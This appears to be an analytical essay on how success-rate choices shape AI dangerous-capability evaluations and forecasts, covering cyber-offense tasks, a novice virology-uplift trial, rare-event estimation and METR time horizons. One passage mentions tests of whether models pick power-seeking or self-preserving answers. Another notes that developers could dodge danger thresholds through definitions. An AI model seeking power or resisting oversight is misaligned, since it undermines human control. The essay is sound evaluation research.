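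For a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI does not explain why it chose 80 percent, but the threshold has two advantages. It is close to what an attacker could count on in a single attempt, which matters when failure has serious consequences. It also gives shorter lengths than a 50 percent threshold would, so the available tests can measure improving models for longer. Those tests are already becoming too short, since the longest takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time.

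Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex complete cyber tasks about three hours long with 50 percent success, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That threshold doesn't measure what someone who could retry freely might achieve. If the hazard rate were constant, as Ord first proposed, the task length at 1 percent success would be about 6.6 times the length at 50 percent, or 20 hours. With the falling hazard rate that Hamilton found (k = 0.6), it would be about 23 times the length, or 70 hours. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data, but they show how much longer the tasks within a patient attacker's reach might be.

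Newer models have done better on other tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, carried out with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts do not show how reliably either model solves each challenge. The count may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but a defender who wants to know what a single intrusion could achieve also needs the success rates.

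### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work meets few of the conditions for easy retries, because attempts take days and a beginner may not know what went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with such work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other half could not use AI.

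The main measure was the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The trial was too small to show much about so rare an outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, at the low rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

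The individual tasks gave weak signs of a benefit. People with access to models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without access. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with access were also more likely to get through. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that model access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

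Small gains like this can matter because of the product rule. The next table uses the earlier example of five independent steps, each with a 30 percent chance of success, and multiplies that chance by the estimate and by the two ends of its interval.

| Effect of the model on each step | Chance per step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (low end) | 22% | 0.05% |
| No effect | 30% | 0.24% |
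| 1.42 times (estimate) | 43% | 1.4% |
| 2.62 times (high end) | 79% | 30% |

A gain of 1.42 times per step makes the whole chain nearly six times as likely to succeed. The interval widens too, ranging from a lower chance of success to a more than hundredfold gain. This range is exaggerated, since a model's effect is unlikely to be at the same extreme on every step. Even so, a trial that only roughly estimates the effect per step leaves the effect on a long project almost unknown.

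In the trial, the gains did not multiply across steps. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32 times, slightly less than for a single typical task. One reason is that the models gave poor help with DNA assembly, often suggesting wrong sequences and materials, and people cannot complete the whole sequence more often than they complete its hardest step. About 16 percent of people with access to models succeeded at DNA assembly, compared with 18 percent of those without.

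Successes were also concentrated in the same people, because some were better at the work overall. If results on different tasks had been unrelated, only 2 to 3 percent of participants would have succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production. But 5 to 7 percent succeeded at both of these and at growing cells.

Unlimited attempts did not make up for low success rates. Participants could repeat any task as often as they liked, but the trial lasted only eight weeks. People who succeeded at the two hardest tasks typically did so on their second attempt, and most people never succeeded. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. A beginner who cannot check a model's advice needs reliable advice that is right the first time, or nearly so.

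The trial is weak evidence about later models. Newer systems make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, people are becoming more practised at using AI, and developers can add tools that automate parts of the work. If a later model gave good advice on DNA assembly, completion rates could rise sharply even without improvement elsewhere. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, though, because Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

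### Estimating rates too low to observe

Testers often want to show that a model's success rate at a dangerous task is extremely low. To show directly, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 2,700, a tester would need about 10,000 complete runs without a success.

Phuong and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that requires less testing, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines it. The tester divides the task into milestones that must be reached in order, prepares a starting point for each, and runs the agent several times from each one. Multiplying the estimated success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone. From these 40 short runs, Phuong and colleagues put an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the success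 rate of a complete run. Ten failures at one milestone are consistent with a success rate of several percent, but multiplying four such rates gives a much smaller number.

The method assumes that the agent has to pass through those milestones and that the prepared starting points resemble the situations it would reach by itself. An agent that finds another route could succeed more often than the product suggests. Also in 2024, Højmark and colleagues reported that such estimates can be lower than agents' success rates on the whole task.

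A limit on one complete run also doesn't cover someone who tries repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk then depends mainly on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 5 percent of the time and has 100 attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 0.06 percent. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance rises to 74 percent.

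They applied this reasoning to the record of 40 failures. Suppose they want to be 97.5 percent confident that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the claim for only ten. The test results are the same in both cases, so a tester who reports only that the agent failed every time leaves out most of what is needed to judge the risk.

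These figures hold only if the agent's chance of success at a milestone never rises above its rate in testing, whatever has happened before. This assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures, or if its attempts all succeed or fail together because of a shared cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test cannot show whether the assumption holds.

### Rare events in a large deployment

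If a model produces some dangerous output once in a million requests, that output will appear once there are enough users, even if nobody tries to cause it.

| Number of requests | Chance of at least one dangerous output |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

A tester who tries 1,000 requests will almost certainly see no dangerous outputs. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the rate of dangerous outputs is probably below 0.3 percent, which would still allow up to 3 million of them in a billion requests.

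Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events from small tests. They start from the fact that requests differ. If request i has a probability p_i of producing the dangerous output, the chance of at least one such output in n requests is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme requests than any test does. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate this probability, p_i, for every request in a test set, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate from them to larger numbers of requests.

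The extrapolation uses a regularity in these extreme values. If the highest probability expected among n requests is written as 10^(−x), x shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests, x has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If x falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability is about 0.2 percent among 10,000 requests, 1.7 percent among 100,000 and 6.5 percent among a million. A behaviour that no test of ordinary size would show could then appear regularly for some users.

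Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated requests for information about dangerous substances. They also tested whether models with different instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When they used 900 requests about dangerous substances to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of their forecasts of the highest probability were that close. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

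Jones and colleagues mostly measured how likely a model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. This probability is easy to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Their method also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. This may hold for ordinary users, whose past requests a developer can sample, but attackers change their approach when it fails.

Testers can also search for a rare behaviour directly, by optimising the prompt or training the model to show it. Jones and colleagues object that this can find behaviours too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss others. The first objection is weaker for models that anyone can download, because someone else could do the same training and make a very rare behaviour reliable.

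### What a danger threshold has to specify

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, meaning levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. Any threshold of this kind needs a success rate before a test can show whether a model has crossed it. If the wording does not supply one, the people who run the test have to choose. Suppose the threshold were that a model "can take over a small, undefended company network". AISI's results would then support different verdicts:

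| Meaning of "can" | Opus 4.6 (0 of 10) | Mythos Preview, April (3 of 10) | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Success in at least half of attempts | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Success in at least 80 percent of attempts | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

A developer under commercial pressure could therefore postpone a verdict by choosing a stricter definition or making fewer attempts, without technically violating its policy. Two careful testers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

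Thresholds that refer to help for human users are also incomplete. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help for novices counts as meaningful. Multiplying a completion rate by 1.4 would raise it from 5 percent to 7 percent, or from 50 percent to 70 percent, but ten times as many additional people would succeed in the second case. A usable threshold would have to state the ratio, the starting rate, who the users are and how long they have.

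The right success-rate threshold depends on the hazard. If an attacker can retry freely, the threshold should be low, perhaps 1 percent or less. If failures are slow or expose the attacker, a higher threshold may be reasonable, unless a single success would be catastrophic.

Low thresholds are expensive to test. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. At $85 each, these would cost about $25,500 for one model on one simulated network.

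## Which success rate a forecast should use

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate METR's time horizons, and the horizon usually quoted is the length of task a model completes half the time. Few companies would give a job to an agent that fails half the time, so critics argue that forecasts should use the task lengths at which models succeed 80 or 99 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

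### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks, which Ord later analysed, also cover machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

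Skilled people then attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

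Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to match the model's record. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon and the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of it. If β is 0.6, they are about a tenth and 1/2,100 of it. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the model spends on it, which is usually several times shorter than a person would take.

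The choice of 50 percent follows a convention in educational testing, where a person's ability is the difficulty of the question they would get right half the time. Ord also gives a statistical reason, which is that the 50 percent point is easier to estimate. An attempt gives the most information about h when its result is hardest to predict. In this model, the information per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 at 50 percent, 0.16 at 80 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent, so a tester who used only tasks that an AI model passes 99 percent of the time would need about 25 times as many attempts to estimate h as precisely.

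Faulty tasks are a bigger problem than the number of attempts. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. If 2 percent of them were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model would appear to have a 99 percent horizon of zero. METR adds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

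### The argument for a higher standard

The critics argue that AI changes the economy when people delegate work to it, and that people will delegate only work it almost always gets right. Models are that reliable only on much shorter tasks, so a forecast based on the 50 percent horizon predicts large effects too early.

Ord holds that much useful work requires 99 percent reliability. METR agrees in part in its January 2026 note on the limits of its measure. It says that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's 50 percent horizon, and that some tasks, where errors have serious consequences and checking is hard, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more.

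In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to calculate that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

The table shows the gap between the horizons on the benchmark itself. The values in the last column come from applying METR's formula to the other two figures. Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent figure is from Naam. METR gives only a lower bound for the model's 50 percent horizon because the suite has too few long tasks.

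| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 99% horizon by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 | 38 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 | 7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 | 19 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 hours | 4 hours | at least 4 | unknown |

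In the last column, Opus 4.5 is far less dependable on tiny tasks than a model released nine months earlier, even though Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was five times as long. More likely, the formula is wrong at high success rates.

### How large the gap really is

METR warns that its 80 percent horizon is not an independent measurement. It comes from a fitted curve with only two parameters, so results on tasks of any length can shift it. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve may become shallower, and the 80 percent horizon can then fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

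Occasional failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures flatten it. In March 2026, METR tested the size of this effect by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the change could only improve the record, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The gap between them shrank from about tenfold to about fourfold.

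METR also tried other reasonable curves. For recent models, these lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. Under that version, Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes, a fivefold gap. The critics are therefore right that the 80 percent horizon is several times shorter, but the tenfold gaps are probably partly due to the method.

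Errors in the task lengths also make the curve less precise. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

The time a task takes people may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80 percent horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, at 15 and 27 minutes,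 both fall within the range where difficulty barely changes. The rise between them may reflect very little improvement, while the later rise to 4 hours may reflect a great deal.

### Whether useful work needs high success

Models that succeed about half the time seem to be valuable to OpenAI's staff, which suggests that people benefit from AI work even when they have to check it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on AI use inside the company, estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That month the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. In a staff survey, the median respondent would give up 30 percent of their team's computing to keep the best coding agents for three months.

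OpenAI sells these agents, and its researchers do not pay the list price. They are also experts who can recognise a bad result, so they are unusually well placed to use an unreliable model. Still, the figures show that a model can be valuable to some users long before anyone can leave it unattended.

Models also succeed much more than half the time on some tasks near their 50 percent horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded in every run on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify the first group might delegate those tasks straight away. But METR now runs each task six times, and six successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate of only 61 percent.

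Success rates also vary with the kind of work, and an average for research tasks hides the differences. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

METR also warns that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work it automates. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

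### Whether the choice changes the trend or only the date

The main defence of the 50 percent horizon is that horizons at other success rates grow just as fast. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80 percent horizon every 204 days. METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If it does, a stricter standard delays every forecast by the same amount of time.

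A fixed delay matters less than an error in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, a model would reach one month of working time, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

Recent figures support equal growth in the 50 and 80 percent horizons only over long periods. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon grew about fivefold and the 80 percent horizon less than twofold. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 80 percent horizon grew 16-fold and the 50 percent horizon at least 16-fold. METR changed its tasks and corrected its fitting method in between, and the 50 percent figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, so that horizon may have grown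 much faster. Equal growth is therefore plausible for 80 percent, but nobody has tested it for 99 percent.

If two horizons do grow at the same rate, the lag between them is

doubling time × log₂(ratio of the horizons).

Ord used this reasoning in 2025. The fourfold gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is two doublings, so at seven months per doubling, models would reach 80 percent success about 14 months after reaching 50 percent on the same tasks.

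Progress has since become faster. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figure has always been the 50 percent horizon, so "can finish" probably means succeeding about half the time.

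The next table converts several possible gaps into delays. Its last column assumes that Astra had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours at its release in September 2026 and that the 3.6-month doubling continues. The 99 percent rows use METR's curve with a slope of 1 and the Weibull curve from Hamilton's analysis, with k set to 0.6.

| Success rate | Ratio to the 50% horizon | Lag, doubling every 7 months | Lag, doubling every 3.6 months | One-month horizon reached |
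|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | none | none | April 2027 |
| 80%, small gap | 4 | 14 months | 7 months | November 2027 |
| 80%, large gap | 11 | 24 months | 12 months | April 2028 |
| 99%, METR's curve | 99 | 46 months | 24 months | April 2029 |
| 99%, Weibull curve | 1,200 | 72 months | 37 months | May 2030 |

These dates are far too precise to use as predictions, but they show how much the choice of success rate matters. Raising the rate from 50 to 80 percent delays the milestone by about a year or less. Raising it to 99 percent delays the milestone by two to three years, and the two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a year.

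Naam disputes that the trend is the same. He finds that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's real research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations implied, so the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening. If that continues, a forecast based on the benchmark will be wrong about the rate of progress as well as the date, whatever success rate it uses.

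Some of Naam's 33-fold gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and in one of its tests they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. Sixteen minutes of an OpenAI researcher's work might therefore correspond to between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale, still well short of the nine hours that the extrapolation gives. The comparison also depends on Naam's adjustment of OpenAI's data for vague or impossible requests, and on four months of results. It is better evidence that the gap is large than that it is widening.

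### People fail long tasks too

A fixed success rate is a stricter standard than people meet. In the 2025 study, METR's contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51 percent. If an AI system had to complete month-long tasks 99 percent of the time to count as matching people, it would need a success rate that the people in the study did not reach on tasks of a few hours.

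One way to take account of this is a human-relative horizon, the longest task at which a model still succeeds at least as often as people do. It is the point where the model's fitted curve crosses the curve for METR's human testers. The model is usually ahead on tasks shorter than this and people on longer ones. An informal analysis of METR's data, posted online in early 2026, gives these figures:

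| | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's human testers | 98 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | | 7.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | about 845,000 years |

The absurd last figure comes from the formula. With natural logarithms, the curves of a model m and of people cross at a task length t where

ln t = (β_m ln h_m − β_people ln h_people) / (β_m − β_people).

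When the two slopes are almost equal, as they were for Opus 4.5, the denominator is close to zero, so the crossing point becomes extremely large and small errors in either slope change it enormously. The fitted human curve gives a success rate of 22 percent on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50 percent of those tasks, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon drops to 36 minutes.

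That assumption is reasonable. METR encouraged its contractors to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish soon, and says they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. An employee with a month-long project can also ask colleagues for help, renegotiate the goal or take another week, none of which counts as failure. So the human data undermines the idea that a model must reach 99 percent before it matches people, but it is too weak to show when a model has matched them.

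A company choosing between an agent and an employee needs to know how they compare, but one deciding whether to remove the person who checks the work needs to know the absolute number of errors. Existing safeguards may also be designed for the kinds of errors that people make.

### From first success to reliable success

METR's results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, allow a small test of whether, and how soon, reliable success follows occasional success. METR listed the six publicly available tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved every time. Opus 4.5 had solved three of them in 25 to 50 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6 solved two of those every time and the third 86 percent of the time. Opus 4.5 had never solved the other three. Opus 4.6 solved one of these every time and another 83 percent of the time, but never solved the third.

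All the partial successes therefore became reliable or nearly so, but two of the three complete failures did too. METR typically makes eight attempts per task, and eight failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 31 percent, so Opus 4.5 may have been able to solve those two occasionally. Six tasks is also a very small sample, and four of them are research engineering tasks that involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at.

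Later data show how long 80 percent reliability takes to follow 50 percent reliability on tasks of the same length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time in February 2025. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, so the lag was at most 12 months, slightly shorter than the 14 that Ord predicted. GPT-5 completed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes half the time in August 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours, so this lag was at most eight months. On METR's kind of task, then, the length that models complete half the time has been a good guide to the length they will complete 80 percent of the time within a year.

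OpenAI's figures follow the same kind of work over time and start from lower rates. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. For the shorter tasks, the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, success would reach 80 percent in about ten months and 99 percent in about 32 months, in the middle of 2029. The model would already be succeeding more often than not for most of that period, as Karpathy's remark that each nine takes constant effort would suggest.

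The wait from 1 to 99 percent would be longer still. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a model's 1 percent horizon is 99 times its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of its 50 percent horizon. The gap between the 1 and 99 percent horizons is therefore a factor of 9,801, or about 13 doublings, which would take nearly eight years at the old pace of seven months per doubling and four years at 3.6 months. These estimates extrapolate the curve far outside the range that anyone has tested, and they describe general progress across many tasks. Training aimed at one particular task, like the unscrambling exercise, can close the gap much faster.

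Models may also keep failing some tasks however good the trend looks. In one of METR's tests, a maintainer needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files of a program, but models failed all 30 attempts. They could reliably add a missing step to a data-processing program, though. A forecast based on the time maintainers needed would have predicted this success but not the failures.

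### What forecasters do in practice

Forecasters use both 50 and 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 50 percent horizon to a month because they could not rule out that a system with such a horizon would transform society, even if it failed half the time. In early 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra also used 50 percent. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives her median forecast for the end of that year as 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only a month later, and if Astra's working week means 40 hours, the year's result is close to the top of her range. Her error came from the growth rate she assumed, not from her choice of success rate.

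The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used an 80 percent success rate in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's work "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By late 2026 in the scenario, models complete tasks that take people months. METR's measurements have not reached that length even at a 50 percent success rate.

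At least one of the group's other assumptions affects its forecasts more than the success rate does. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 99 percent in the table above moved a milestone by two or three years. The group's later model predicts when an AI system will be able to do all of a leading AI company's coding. METR points out that changing one number in that model, which sets how much easier each doubling becomes than the last, can move the predicted date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

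Other forecasts imply a reliability requirement without stating a number. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts of when AI could fully automate AI research, and he puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. "Fully" rules out a person who catches the mistakes, so the system must either make few mistakes or find and fix its own. A modest success rate per attempt could be enough for tasks where the system can check its results, such as making a program run faster, but not for tasks like choosing which research to pursue.

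Models also do worst on that second kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Changing the required success rate on software tasks would not make a forecast more accurate for this work. METR's earlier research found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a much bigger difference than the one between horizons at 50 and 80 percent success.

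A reasonable choice of success rate depends on the event being forecast:

| Event | Suitable success rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement from one model to the next | 50% | Testers can measure it most precisely |
| Use by people who check the work | The rate at which attempts and checks cost less than doing the task by hand, often below 50% | Users discard the failures |
| Use without supervision | 98% or more where errors are costly | Nobody catches the failures |
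| Harm by someone who can retry freely | About 1% or lower | One success is enough |

METR's data is well suited to forecasting the first of these events but poorly suited to the last two. It includes too few good short tasks to pin down the 99 percent horizon and too few long tasks to pin down the 1 percent horizon. If Astra's 50 percent horizon is 40 hours and its curve has a slope of 1, its 1 percent horizon is about 4,000 hours, or two years of a person's work. The longest task in the suite that METR used until this year takes about 30 hours. The benchmark has no task long enough that a leading model would succeed only once in a hundred tries, so a forecast of what a patient attacker could achieve has to come from many attempts at particular hazardous tasks.
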